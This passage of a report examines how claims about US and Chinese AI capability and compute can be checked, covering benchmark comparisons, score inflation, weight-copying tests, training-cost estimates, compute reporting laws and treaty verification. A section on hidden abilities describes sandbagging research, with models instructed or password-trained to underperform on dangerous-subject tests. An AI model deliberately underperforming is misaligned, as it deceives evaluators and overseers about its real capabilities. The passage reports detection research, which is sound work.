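| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Secret | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly secret | 46 | 63 | 79 |

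To combine such scores, CAISI used a method from school examinations, which treats models as students. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, then

P(model i solves task j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A computer calculates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's (10 to the power of 460/400). On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

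Much of the gap can be explained by DeepSeek reporting the benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI could not do the same because it had committed to a list of benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 did best on public questions, which could mean that its developers had trained it on them, but selective reporting is a simpler explanation because V4 also did badly on the public cybersecurity test (a score estimated from a sample of the tasks).

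Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged the model's overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench and 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 and 87 percent. These findings count heavily against Z.ai's claim, although the company had limited it to standard benchmarks and similar amounts of text per task. CAISI did agree with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

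### A tester with an interest in the result

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so a finding that Chinese models had caught up would have been unwelcome. President Trump's AI plan had ordered the tests, and when CAISI published the first one of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

CAISI's published cost comparisons have favored both American and Chinese models. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 that V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are also public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat those tests on V4 and publish any errors it found.

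Nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions secret. This protects the test from leaks, but readers have to trust CAISI about a test that produced some of the largest gaps. CAISI also gives equal weight to five domains, including cybersecurity, where V4 is weak, and mathematics, where it is strong. Another reasonable choice of weights could raise or lower the eight-month figure.

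In its tests of ability, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards turned off so that they would not refuse tasks. This is a fair way to measure capability, but members of the public, who can use only the versions with safeguards, might find a smaller American lead in hacking tasks.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, which put it four months behind the frontier. CAISI had also found the two models comparable in cybersecurity. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 nearly seven months behind. Because Britain is an American ally, a test by a neutral country, or by Chinese and American experts together, would carry more weight with both governments.

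UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before the company had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted allowed only some of the usual tests. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a test of 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

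The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot had claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. The joint test refutes that claim for hacking, but it covered no other subject, so K3 could still have matched the American models at writing or mathematics.

Even a single tester's scores for the same model can differ between reports. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on the test of software flaws, with an error of 0.9 points. The joint report two weeks later gave it 24 percent, which is a small change but larger than that error.

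### How far behind is China?

Private estimates of the gap vary so much partly because they use different units:

| Period | Estimate | Gap between leading Chinese or open-weight models and the leading American or closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 8 points on its index |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3 percent |
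| Late October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3 points |
| Early December 2026 | EconoTimes, from Artificial Analysis | 11 to 12 points |

Epoch AI counts the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same gap from a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence had found a gap of 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, would continue that trend.

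A small gap between two models' scores can mean a large difference in how often they make mistakes. On CAISI's science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, so V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

Timing matters even more. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world and said that its release as an open-weight model would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that six weeks later the same model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. It had fallen behind because American companies had released stronger models, and a government could truthfully quote either number.

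EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model, which sounds much closer than a gap of 12 points. But a time gap can be measured only for a level the follower has already reached. If the leader suddenly jumps ahead, nobody can measure how long catching up will take until the follower has done it. UK AISI gives the same warning about its figure of four to seven months, because two American models had made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026.

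Chance creates another bias. The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky in its test. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this could favour closed models, because benchmark organisers usually test more of them, giving closed models more chances to cross early by luck. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance, because a single number doesn't show which abilities are being compared.

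### How benchmark scores become too high

**Training on the test** is the best-known problem. Benchmarks circulate on the internet, and developers train models on internet text, so a model may have seen the answers even if nobody meant to cheat. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of school mathematics problems to match a popular public one. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both. Such a drop suggests that a model memorised answers, provided the new questions are no harder. Keeping the questions secret prevents this until someone leaks them or the developer records them when testers enter them through its interface.

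Developers can also **test many versions and publish the best**. Suppose a company makes 27 versions of a model, each of which really solves 70 percent of tasks, and tests each on 100 questions. The typical error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 4.6 percentage points

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model whose true score is 70 percent, and the typical error is about 4.5 points, the highest score will be about 79 percent. The company can then report a gain of nine points without having improved the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Meta advertised the second-place rank of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Evaluators can avoid both problems by retesting the winning version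 on new questions and by testing the version that customers get.

**A special set-up** can raise a score without any change to the model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics questions, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Extra attempts help more. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). Kimi K3 usually got about halfway through the simulated network attack, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the claim that it can complete the attack is also true. Testers therefore need to give every model the same tools, number of attempts and amount of text, and publish what they allowed.

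### Did a "national" model start from someone else's?

Governments sometimes claim that a model was developed domestically and performs well. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams for a state-backed project to build AI models "from scratch", meaning each team had to train its own model. In January 2026 critics accused several teams of using Chinese work.

The accusation against Upstage, a start-up, came from Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean AI company. Ko compared its model, Solar Open 100B, with Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and found a cosine similarity of 0.989 between some of their weights. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. But the weights that Ko chose, which rescale signals between layers, normally start at 1 and stay positive. For two unrelated lists with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the expected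 similarity is about

μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)

If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, that comes to 0.99, so two independent models could easily produce a result of 0.989. Upstage showed outside experts its training logs and saved copies of the unfinished model, and Ko apologised for not checking the claim more carefully.

The evidence against Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, was much stronger. The part of its model that processes images matched the one in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a correlation of about 0.99. Correlation subtracts the averages, so it should be close to zero for unrelated lists of numbers. Naver admitted using the Qwen component, but called this a deliberate engineering choice and said it had developed the core language model itself. The government still dropped Naver from the project for failing its originality rule. The two sides could both be right about the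 facts, because they disagreed about how much of a model has to be new.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B to make its own model, Pangu Pro MoE. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of both models, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns from first layer to last. This was a reason to investigate but fell well short of proof, because the method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, and similar designs or training methods could give two models similar patterns. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said that it had used some open-source code in accordance with the licences. A second anonymous account, supposedly from a member of the Pangu team, also alleged copying, but outsiders had no way to check it.

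A better test uses the fact that the internal units of a model have no natural order. If two teams train models separately, unit 7 in one has nothing to do with unit 7 in the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues turned this into a calculation:

1. Compare the two models' weights unit by unit and record how similar they are.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged, and compare again.
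3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times. If the original order matches better than every shuffled one, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 1,000.

Someone who had copied a model could shuffle its units to hide the copying, so investigators may first have to match units that behave alike in the two models. Heavy retraining or a change of design makes copying harder to recognise. The test also requires the weights of both models, so it cannot be used on most closed models.

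Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee has an interest in that conclusion, because its report calls for America to build an alternative to Chinese models. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has disclosed that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of basic training. Because these answers are scattered across the web, it is hard for developers to avoid training on them by accident, so a developer that does it deliberately can easily deny it.

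Moonshot says that K3's improvement came mainly from its original design rather than from copying other models. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. 佘's argument is weak because Moonshot could have done that training with answers it already had from American models, if it had any. The American companies' records of suspicious accounts would be better evidence for either side, if neutral experts could examine them.

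### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.576 million, far less than people assumed American companies were spending. It got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token makes it possible to check the hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

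6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main part of the training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, which works out to 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35 percent of an H800's peak at 16 bits, or 17 percent of its peak at 8 bits, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both rates are ordinary. With the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it had used, this part of the training would have taken 54 days.

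The claim is therefore physically possible, but the check can't confirm it. If the real number of hours had been 50 percent higher, as ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino assumed when estimating China's demand for chips, each chip would have run at 23 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is just as plausible. Outsiders can count the parameters in the released file, but the figures for tokens and hours come only from DeepSeek.

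The bigger mistake was in how people read the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the price of buying chips. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both numbers could be right, because they cover different spending. A minister who compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget would be making a false comparison, even if the figure is accurate.

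### Models that nobody has released

A test can show that a released model is worse than its developer claims, but not that the developer or its government has nothing better. UK AISI thinks even its results for open-weight models are probably slightly too low, because it did not look for the prompts and tools that would get the most out of each model.

Developers on both sides use models before they release them, and the delays change the comparison:

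real gap = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

If released Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, and American companies hold their models back for two months while Chinese companies hold theirs back for six, the real gap is four months. If the delays are reversed, the gap is twelve months. The House committee believes China deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries depend on it. If so, Chinese companies have a reason to release good models quickly, but a military laboratory would not.

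A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to fail questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still answering general questions well. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password. A government that wanted to avoid alarming a rival could submit a model like that for testing.

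Some sandbagging is detectable because it pushes a model's score below what guessing would give. On 100 questions with four possible answers each, guessing gives about 25 right. A model that gets only 10 right almost certainly can recognize some of the right answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a model that sandbags carefully enough to score about 25.

Access to a model's weights helps testers find abilities that the model hides. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. It found that retraining a locked model on a few good examples was often enough to recover the ability, sometimes in subjects that the examples did not cover. A tester who can only send questions through an interface can't retrain the model unless the developer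 allows it.

| Criterion | Seismic yield | Test of a released model | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | High: foreign stations record the waves | High with downloaded weights, lower through an interface | High if both models are open-weight |
| Cost of faking | High for a large yield | High on new, secret questions; low on public ones | Low for distillation; higher for hiding copied weights |
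| Size of error | About a factor of three if the geology is uncertain | Months, depending on the subjects and the set-up | Small for an unaltered copy, large after heavy retraining |
| Direction detected | Inflated yields | Inflated ability; some deliberate underperformance | False claims of originality |
| Cooperation needed | None, though test explosions with a known yield help | Weights, or a trustworthy interface | Both sets of weights |

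Counting a country's chips puts an upper limit on the models it could have trained, but the limit is very loose. In 100 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do about ten times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. China's official total computing power in June 2026 was equivalent to more than 200 such clusters.

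## What verification could do in compute reporting and an AI agreement

Outsiders can check an AI figure much more easily if the company or government that published it also hands over the records behind it. Some laws already require companies to report on their models and data centres, but hardly any require them to disclose how many AI chips they have. An agreement between rival states would need much more, including a list of every large site, the right to visit them, and a way to look for unlisted sites.

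### What companies have to report now

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe must document how much computation, time and energy went into training it. The company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's AI Office can demand the documents and test the model. Since August 2026 it can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documents are not public, and the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

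A separate European energy law covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to run about 340 H100s. Their operators report electricity use, water use and installed power every year. The law covers much smaller sites than people can recognise in satellite images. But operators don't have to report the number or type of AI chips, and the EU publishes only totals.

The United States briefly had something closer to a compute register. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of any cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026 he brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels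 Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Some American states have gone further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't have to reveal how much computation they used. New York has passed a similar law that is due to take effect in January 2027.

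| Rule | Main figures or documents | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation, time and energy used in training | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| EU data centre reporting | Electricity, water and installed power of each site | European and national authorities; the public sees only totals |
| California's law on frontier AI | Safety plans, model reports and serious incidents | The state's attorney general, who can sue over false statements |
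| US federal agreement of September 2026 | Mainly self-regulation | Mainly the companies themselves |

### Checks that regulators could add now

In the EU, companies have a reason to understate how much computation they used to train a model, because models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations avoid the strictest rules. The European Commission's guidelines let companies estimate the figure either by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time, or by counting six operations per parameter per training token. A regulator could require both estimates and compare them.

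Suppose a company says that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That training would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, safely below the limit. But if the company also reports that 16,000 H100s worked on the model for 60 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips performed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly five times as many. The chips may have spent most of that time on failed experiments, but the company would have to show what they were doing.

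Electricity use provides another check. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. If each chip and its share of cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, that uses nearly 10 gigawatt-hours. If a company reported only 2 gigawatt-hours, one of its figures would be wrong, unless it had used much more efficient chips. European regulators could check the electricity figure against data centre reports, but only if the company trained the model in Europe. For a model trained in Texas or Inner Mongolia, they would need the operator's electricity bills.

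Regulators could also ask chip sellers for delivery records, use satellite images to check when a building opened, and make a few unannounced visits a year, all without new technology.

A government that publishes a national total could make it far easier to check by also releasing, for each large site, the number of chips of each model, their owner, their location, the date they entered service and the precision used to calculate their speed. China's register already collects data from individual centres. Publishing the chip models alone would show whether operators had entered the inflated "sparse" speeds that some manufacturers advertise. The Chinese government has an obvious reason not to publish the models, because the list might reveal smuggled chips.

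### What an agreement would have to check

A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size, or require companies to test each powerful model before they release it. Either way, inspectors would need to know which models the chips had trained and run. Baker and colleagues divide this work into two parts. One is to check the uses of computing power that a state has declared:

- whether the declared training really produced the declared model, and whether that model produced the outputs attributed to it
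- whether the model has the properties that the rules require, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous knowledge

The other is to look for undeclared uses:

- whether the work declared at known data centres accounts for everything their chips could have done
- whether anyone has a hidden data centre, or many small groups of chips that could work together

Baker and colleagues propose a framework for verifying projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It does not cover smaller projects. The framework draws on six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that evaded one would still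 have to evade the other five.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost at once, but the technical methods depend on solving many problems first, such as how to find a secret weakness that a manufacturer has built into thousands of chips.

Declared work is private, and an inspector who copied a company's model to test it could also steal it. If the work is re-run, it would therefore be in a small, secure data centre that both sides have inspected and both guard, and only the verdict would leave the building. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the centre's chips, which will be hard because American and Chinese companies design most such chips.

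Even perfect verification would only show that a state had followed the rules as written. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power, inspectors might prove that the training run stayed under 10²⁵ operations and still miss the danger.

### How soon the methods could be ready

The lowest-tech method is available today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. Most of the other mechanisms it covers need years of research first.

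One alternative to cameras is a chip that can prove where it is. Trusted servers around the world would send it a message and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer in its place.

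Another option is a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the work the chip's owner had declared. The paper estimates that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Suppose a group of 128 chips could exchange only 10 megabytes a second with anything outside the group. That is plenty for sending text to users, but groups training a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours. Training methods that compress these updates or exchange them less often would weaken the restriction.

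Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool computing power for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
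| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings deliberately use worst-case assumptions, such as that states will be able to train large models across many small sites and that a treaty will cover even secret military and intelligence work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful about an early start because it lets physical access substitute for missing technology. A state that allowed foreign inspectors to stay inside its data centres could prove a good deal today. The disagreement is therefore more about how much access a government would tolerate than about engineering.

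### Why hidden chips become the main problem

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement on AI hardware involves watching the chips that states have declared, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. They ask which of these tasks becomes impossible first as dangerous models need less computing power.

Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones both have crude but reliable fallbacks. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. If a chip factory refuses monitors, governments could halt its production. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

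The fallback for new chips depends on China's cooperation. ChinaTalk attributes about half of the computing power in China to Chinese manufacturers, and foreign suppliers can't simply shut down those manufacturers' factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states will carry out the necessary controls and don't study how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the limit falls. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. This table shows how many H100s someone would need to reach each limit in 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed:

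| Banned above | H100s needed | Approximate power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 325,000 | 325 MW | Very probably |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,250 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 0.3 MW | No |

A violator who could wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips. Existing records can set an upper limit on how many chips a violator might have. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million AI chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search for their owners, more than enough to break any of the limits in the table. If states tracked every new chip from the start, however, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as the old chips wore out.

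Research is even easier to hide than training, because some of it needs only a few chips and nobody has a way to find every small group of chips in the world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the study, researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

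### People who know about a secret project

A secret AI project needs people as well as chips, so inspectors could also look for the people involved. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable AI, few enough that many of them could be tracked under an agreement.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government's secret project would need protection as well as money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

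The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of staff on a project. If each of 200 staff had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. With 20 staff it would be 18 percent. Real projects would leak less often than this, because their leaders would choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which reduces the number of people who need to know.

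Inspectors who receive a tip must be able to act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. No government has used this power. An AI treaty could copy the rule, but governments may again be reluctant to accuse a rival in public, or to reveal a secret source by naming the building where the violation is happening.

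### How many sites to inspect

Random visits work well against widespread falsification of declared sites. Suppose a country declares 400 data centres and falsifies the figures for 20 of them. Inspectors choose 50 sites at random. The chance that the first site is honest is 380 in 400, the chance that the next one is also honest is 379 in 399, and so on, which gives

chance of missing all 20 = (380/400) × (379/399) × … × (331/351) = about 6 percent

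Inspectors therefore have a 94 percent chance of visiting at least one falsified site. If they drew a fresh sample the next year and the country hadn't changed its figures, the chance over both years would exceed 99 percent.

If the country had falsified only two sites, the chance of catching at least one in a year would be 23 percent. If it had falsified only one, inspectors would have to visit 380 of the 400 sites to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. They could do better by always visiting the largest sites, where a false figure matters most, and using statistical screening to choose some of the others. They should still pick some sites at random, so that an operator who knows the screening rules can't be sure of avoiding a visit.

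Inspectors who choose sites only from a government's list will never visit an undeclared one, whether they choose 50 of the 400 declared sites or all of them.

### Caps that reward exaggeration

An agreement might limit each country to a percentage of the computing power it had at the start. This seems fair, but it rewards a country for exaggerating its starting point. Suppose a country has 1 million H100e and the agreement requires everyone to cut 20 percent from the figure they declare:

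| Declared (H100e) | Limit after the 20 percent cut | Effect on a country that really has 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 800,000 | Must give up 200,000 |
| 1.25 million | 1 million | Gives up nothing |
| 1.5 million | 1.2 million | May add 200,000 |

A country could inflate its figure in the first year and understate it in later years, since it would have a reason to hide any chips above its limit once the agreement was in force.

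Sales and trade records would catch only the largest exaggerations. The count of chips inside China could be about a quarter too high or half too low, so it couldn't rule out a declaration of 1.25 million chips by a country that has 1 million. Serial numbers would work much better. Each state would have to list the serial number of every chip in its baseline, and inspectors would pick some at random and ask to see those chips. If a fifth of the chips on the list didn't exist, a request for 20 of them would expose at least one missing chip 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰).

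Inspectors would also need to see the chips working. Otherwise a state could count broken chips in its baseline and replace them with working ones later. Chip makers' records would help show whether a serial number was genuine and whether the chip had been sold to someone else. These records are most useful if negotiators set the baseline at a date before the talks began, when nobody yet had a reason to falsify it.

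A limit set as a fixed number of chips would remove the reward for exaggeration, but it would make hiding chips more attractive to the country with the most, which would also have to accept the largest cut. An honest baseline would expose people who bought smuggled chips. An amnesty for chips acquired before the agreement would remove one reason to leave them out of the baseline.

| Criterion | Random visits | Register of serial numbers | Whistleblowers and interviews |
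|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | Medium: inspectors choose the sites, but from the state's list | High for foreign chips, lower for domestic ones | High if informants can speak safely |
| Cost of faking | High: a false site would need real equipment | High for invented chips, lower for chips falsely reported broken | High for a large project, low for a small and loyal one |
| Size of error | A 6 percent chance of missing 20 false sites in 400, and 77 percent of missing two | Small for listed chips; perhaps a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for | Unknown |
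| Direction detected | Both, at declared sites only | Mainly inflation, plus new chips that disappear | Mainly hiding |
| Cooperation needed | Access at short notice | Records from chip makers and owners | Legal protection and access to staff |

### Gan's model of a pause that runs out

Verification has to be quick as well as accurate, because a government that discovers a rival's secret project too late can't do much about it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. If the follower secretly carried on from the first day, it would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months.

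Each country can keep the agreement or cheat. Gan assigns a value to each outcome, before subtracting the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other side cheats | 0.6 |

Monitoring detects cheating an average of m times a month. If a country has w months to respond before its rival's advance becomes decisive, it detects the cheating in time with probability 1 − e^(−m·w). If it does, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get the value of a race, 1.0.

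The agreement has to pass two tests. Cheating must not pay, which means that

(chance of being caught) × 1.0 + (chance of getting away with it) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires at least a 32 percent chance of timely detection, or m × w of at least 0.383. Monitoring also reduces the value of cooperating for each country to 2.5 − 27 × m. Neither country will sign if that is below 1.0, the value of a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. An agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

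The time available falls during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later makes faster progress:

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
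| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries can support the agreement until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the required response time would be 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the countries would never reach an agreement. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

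Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and no evidence supports those numbers. The model also assumes that every alarm is true and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If the leader's advance became decisive sooner as its computing power grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4. Perhaps the most important assumption is that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In the model's own simulation, a follower that cheats overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

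The dates are therefore no guide to how long a real agreement would last, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. It shows why a treaty could fail even if inspectors were good at finding violations, because the burden of finding them fast enough might outweigh the treaty's benefits. It also suggests a remedy. The catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a freeze on new chips, verified with the help of the chip-counting methods, would stop it from shrinking.

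Hidden chips would shorten the response time from the first day. In a simpler version of Gan's model with constant research speed, the follower again catches up in 12 months. If it secretly had four times the computing power it declared, its own research would go twice as fast, and it would catch up in about 8 months. The leader would be counting on about 50 percent more time than it had.

An agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do equal amounts of safety research, which would make a pause safer and more valuable. In the main example, this extends cooperation to month 25.5. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

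### When transparency is dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections can fail, whatever their price, because the information a state must reveal to prove to a rival that it is complying may also help the rival attack it. If no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. One of their main cases is Iraq, whose government feared after the 1991 Gulf War that inspections would expose its weaknesses to its enemies.

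A full declaration of AI computing power would carry similar risks. It would list the buildings that a rival might want to bomb, sabotage or hack. Inspectors could learn how a company trains its models and which data centres serve the army.

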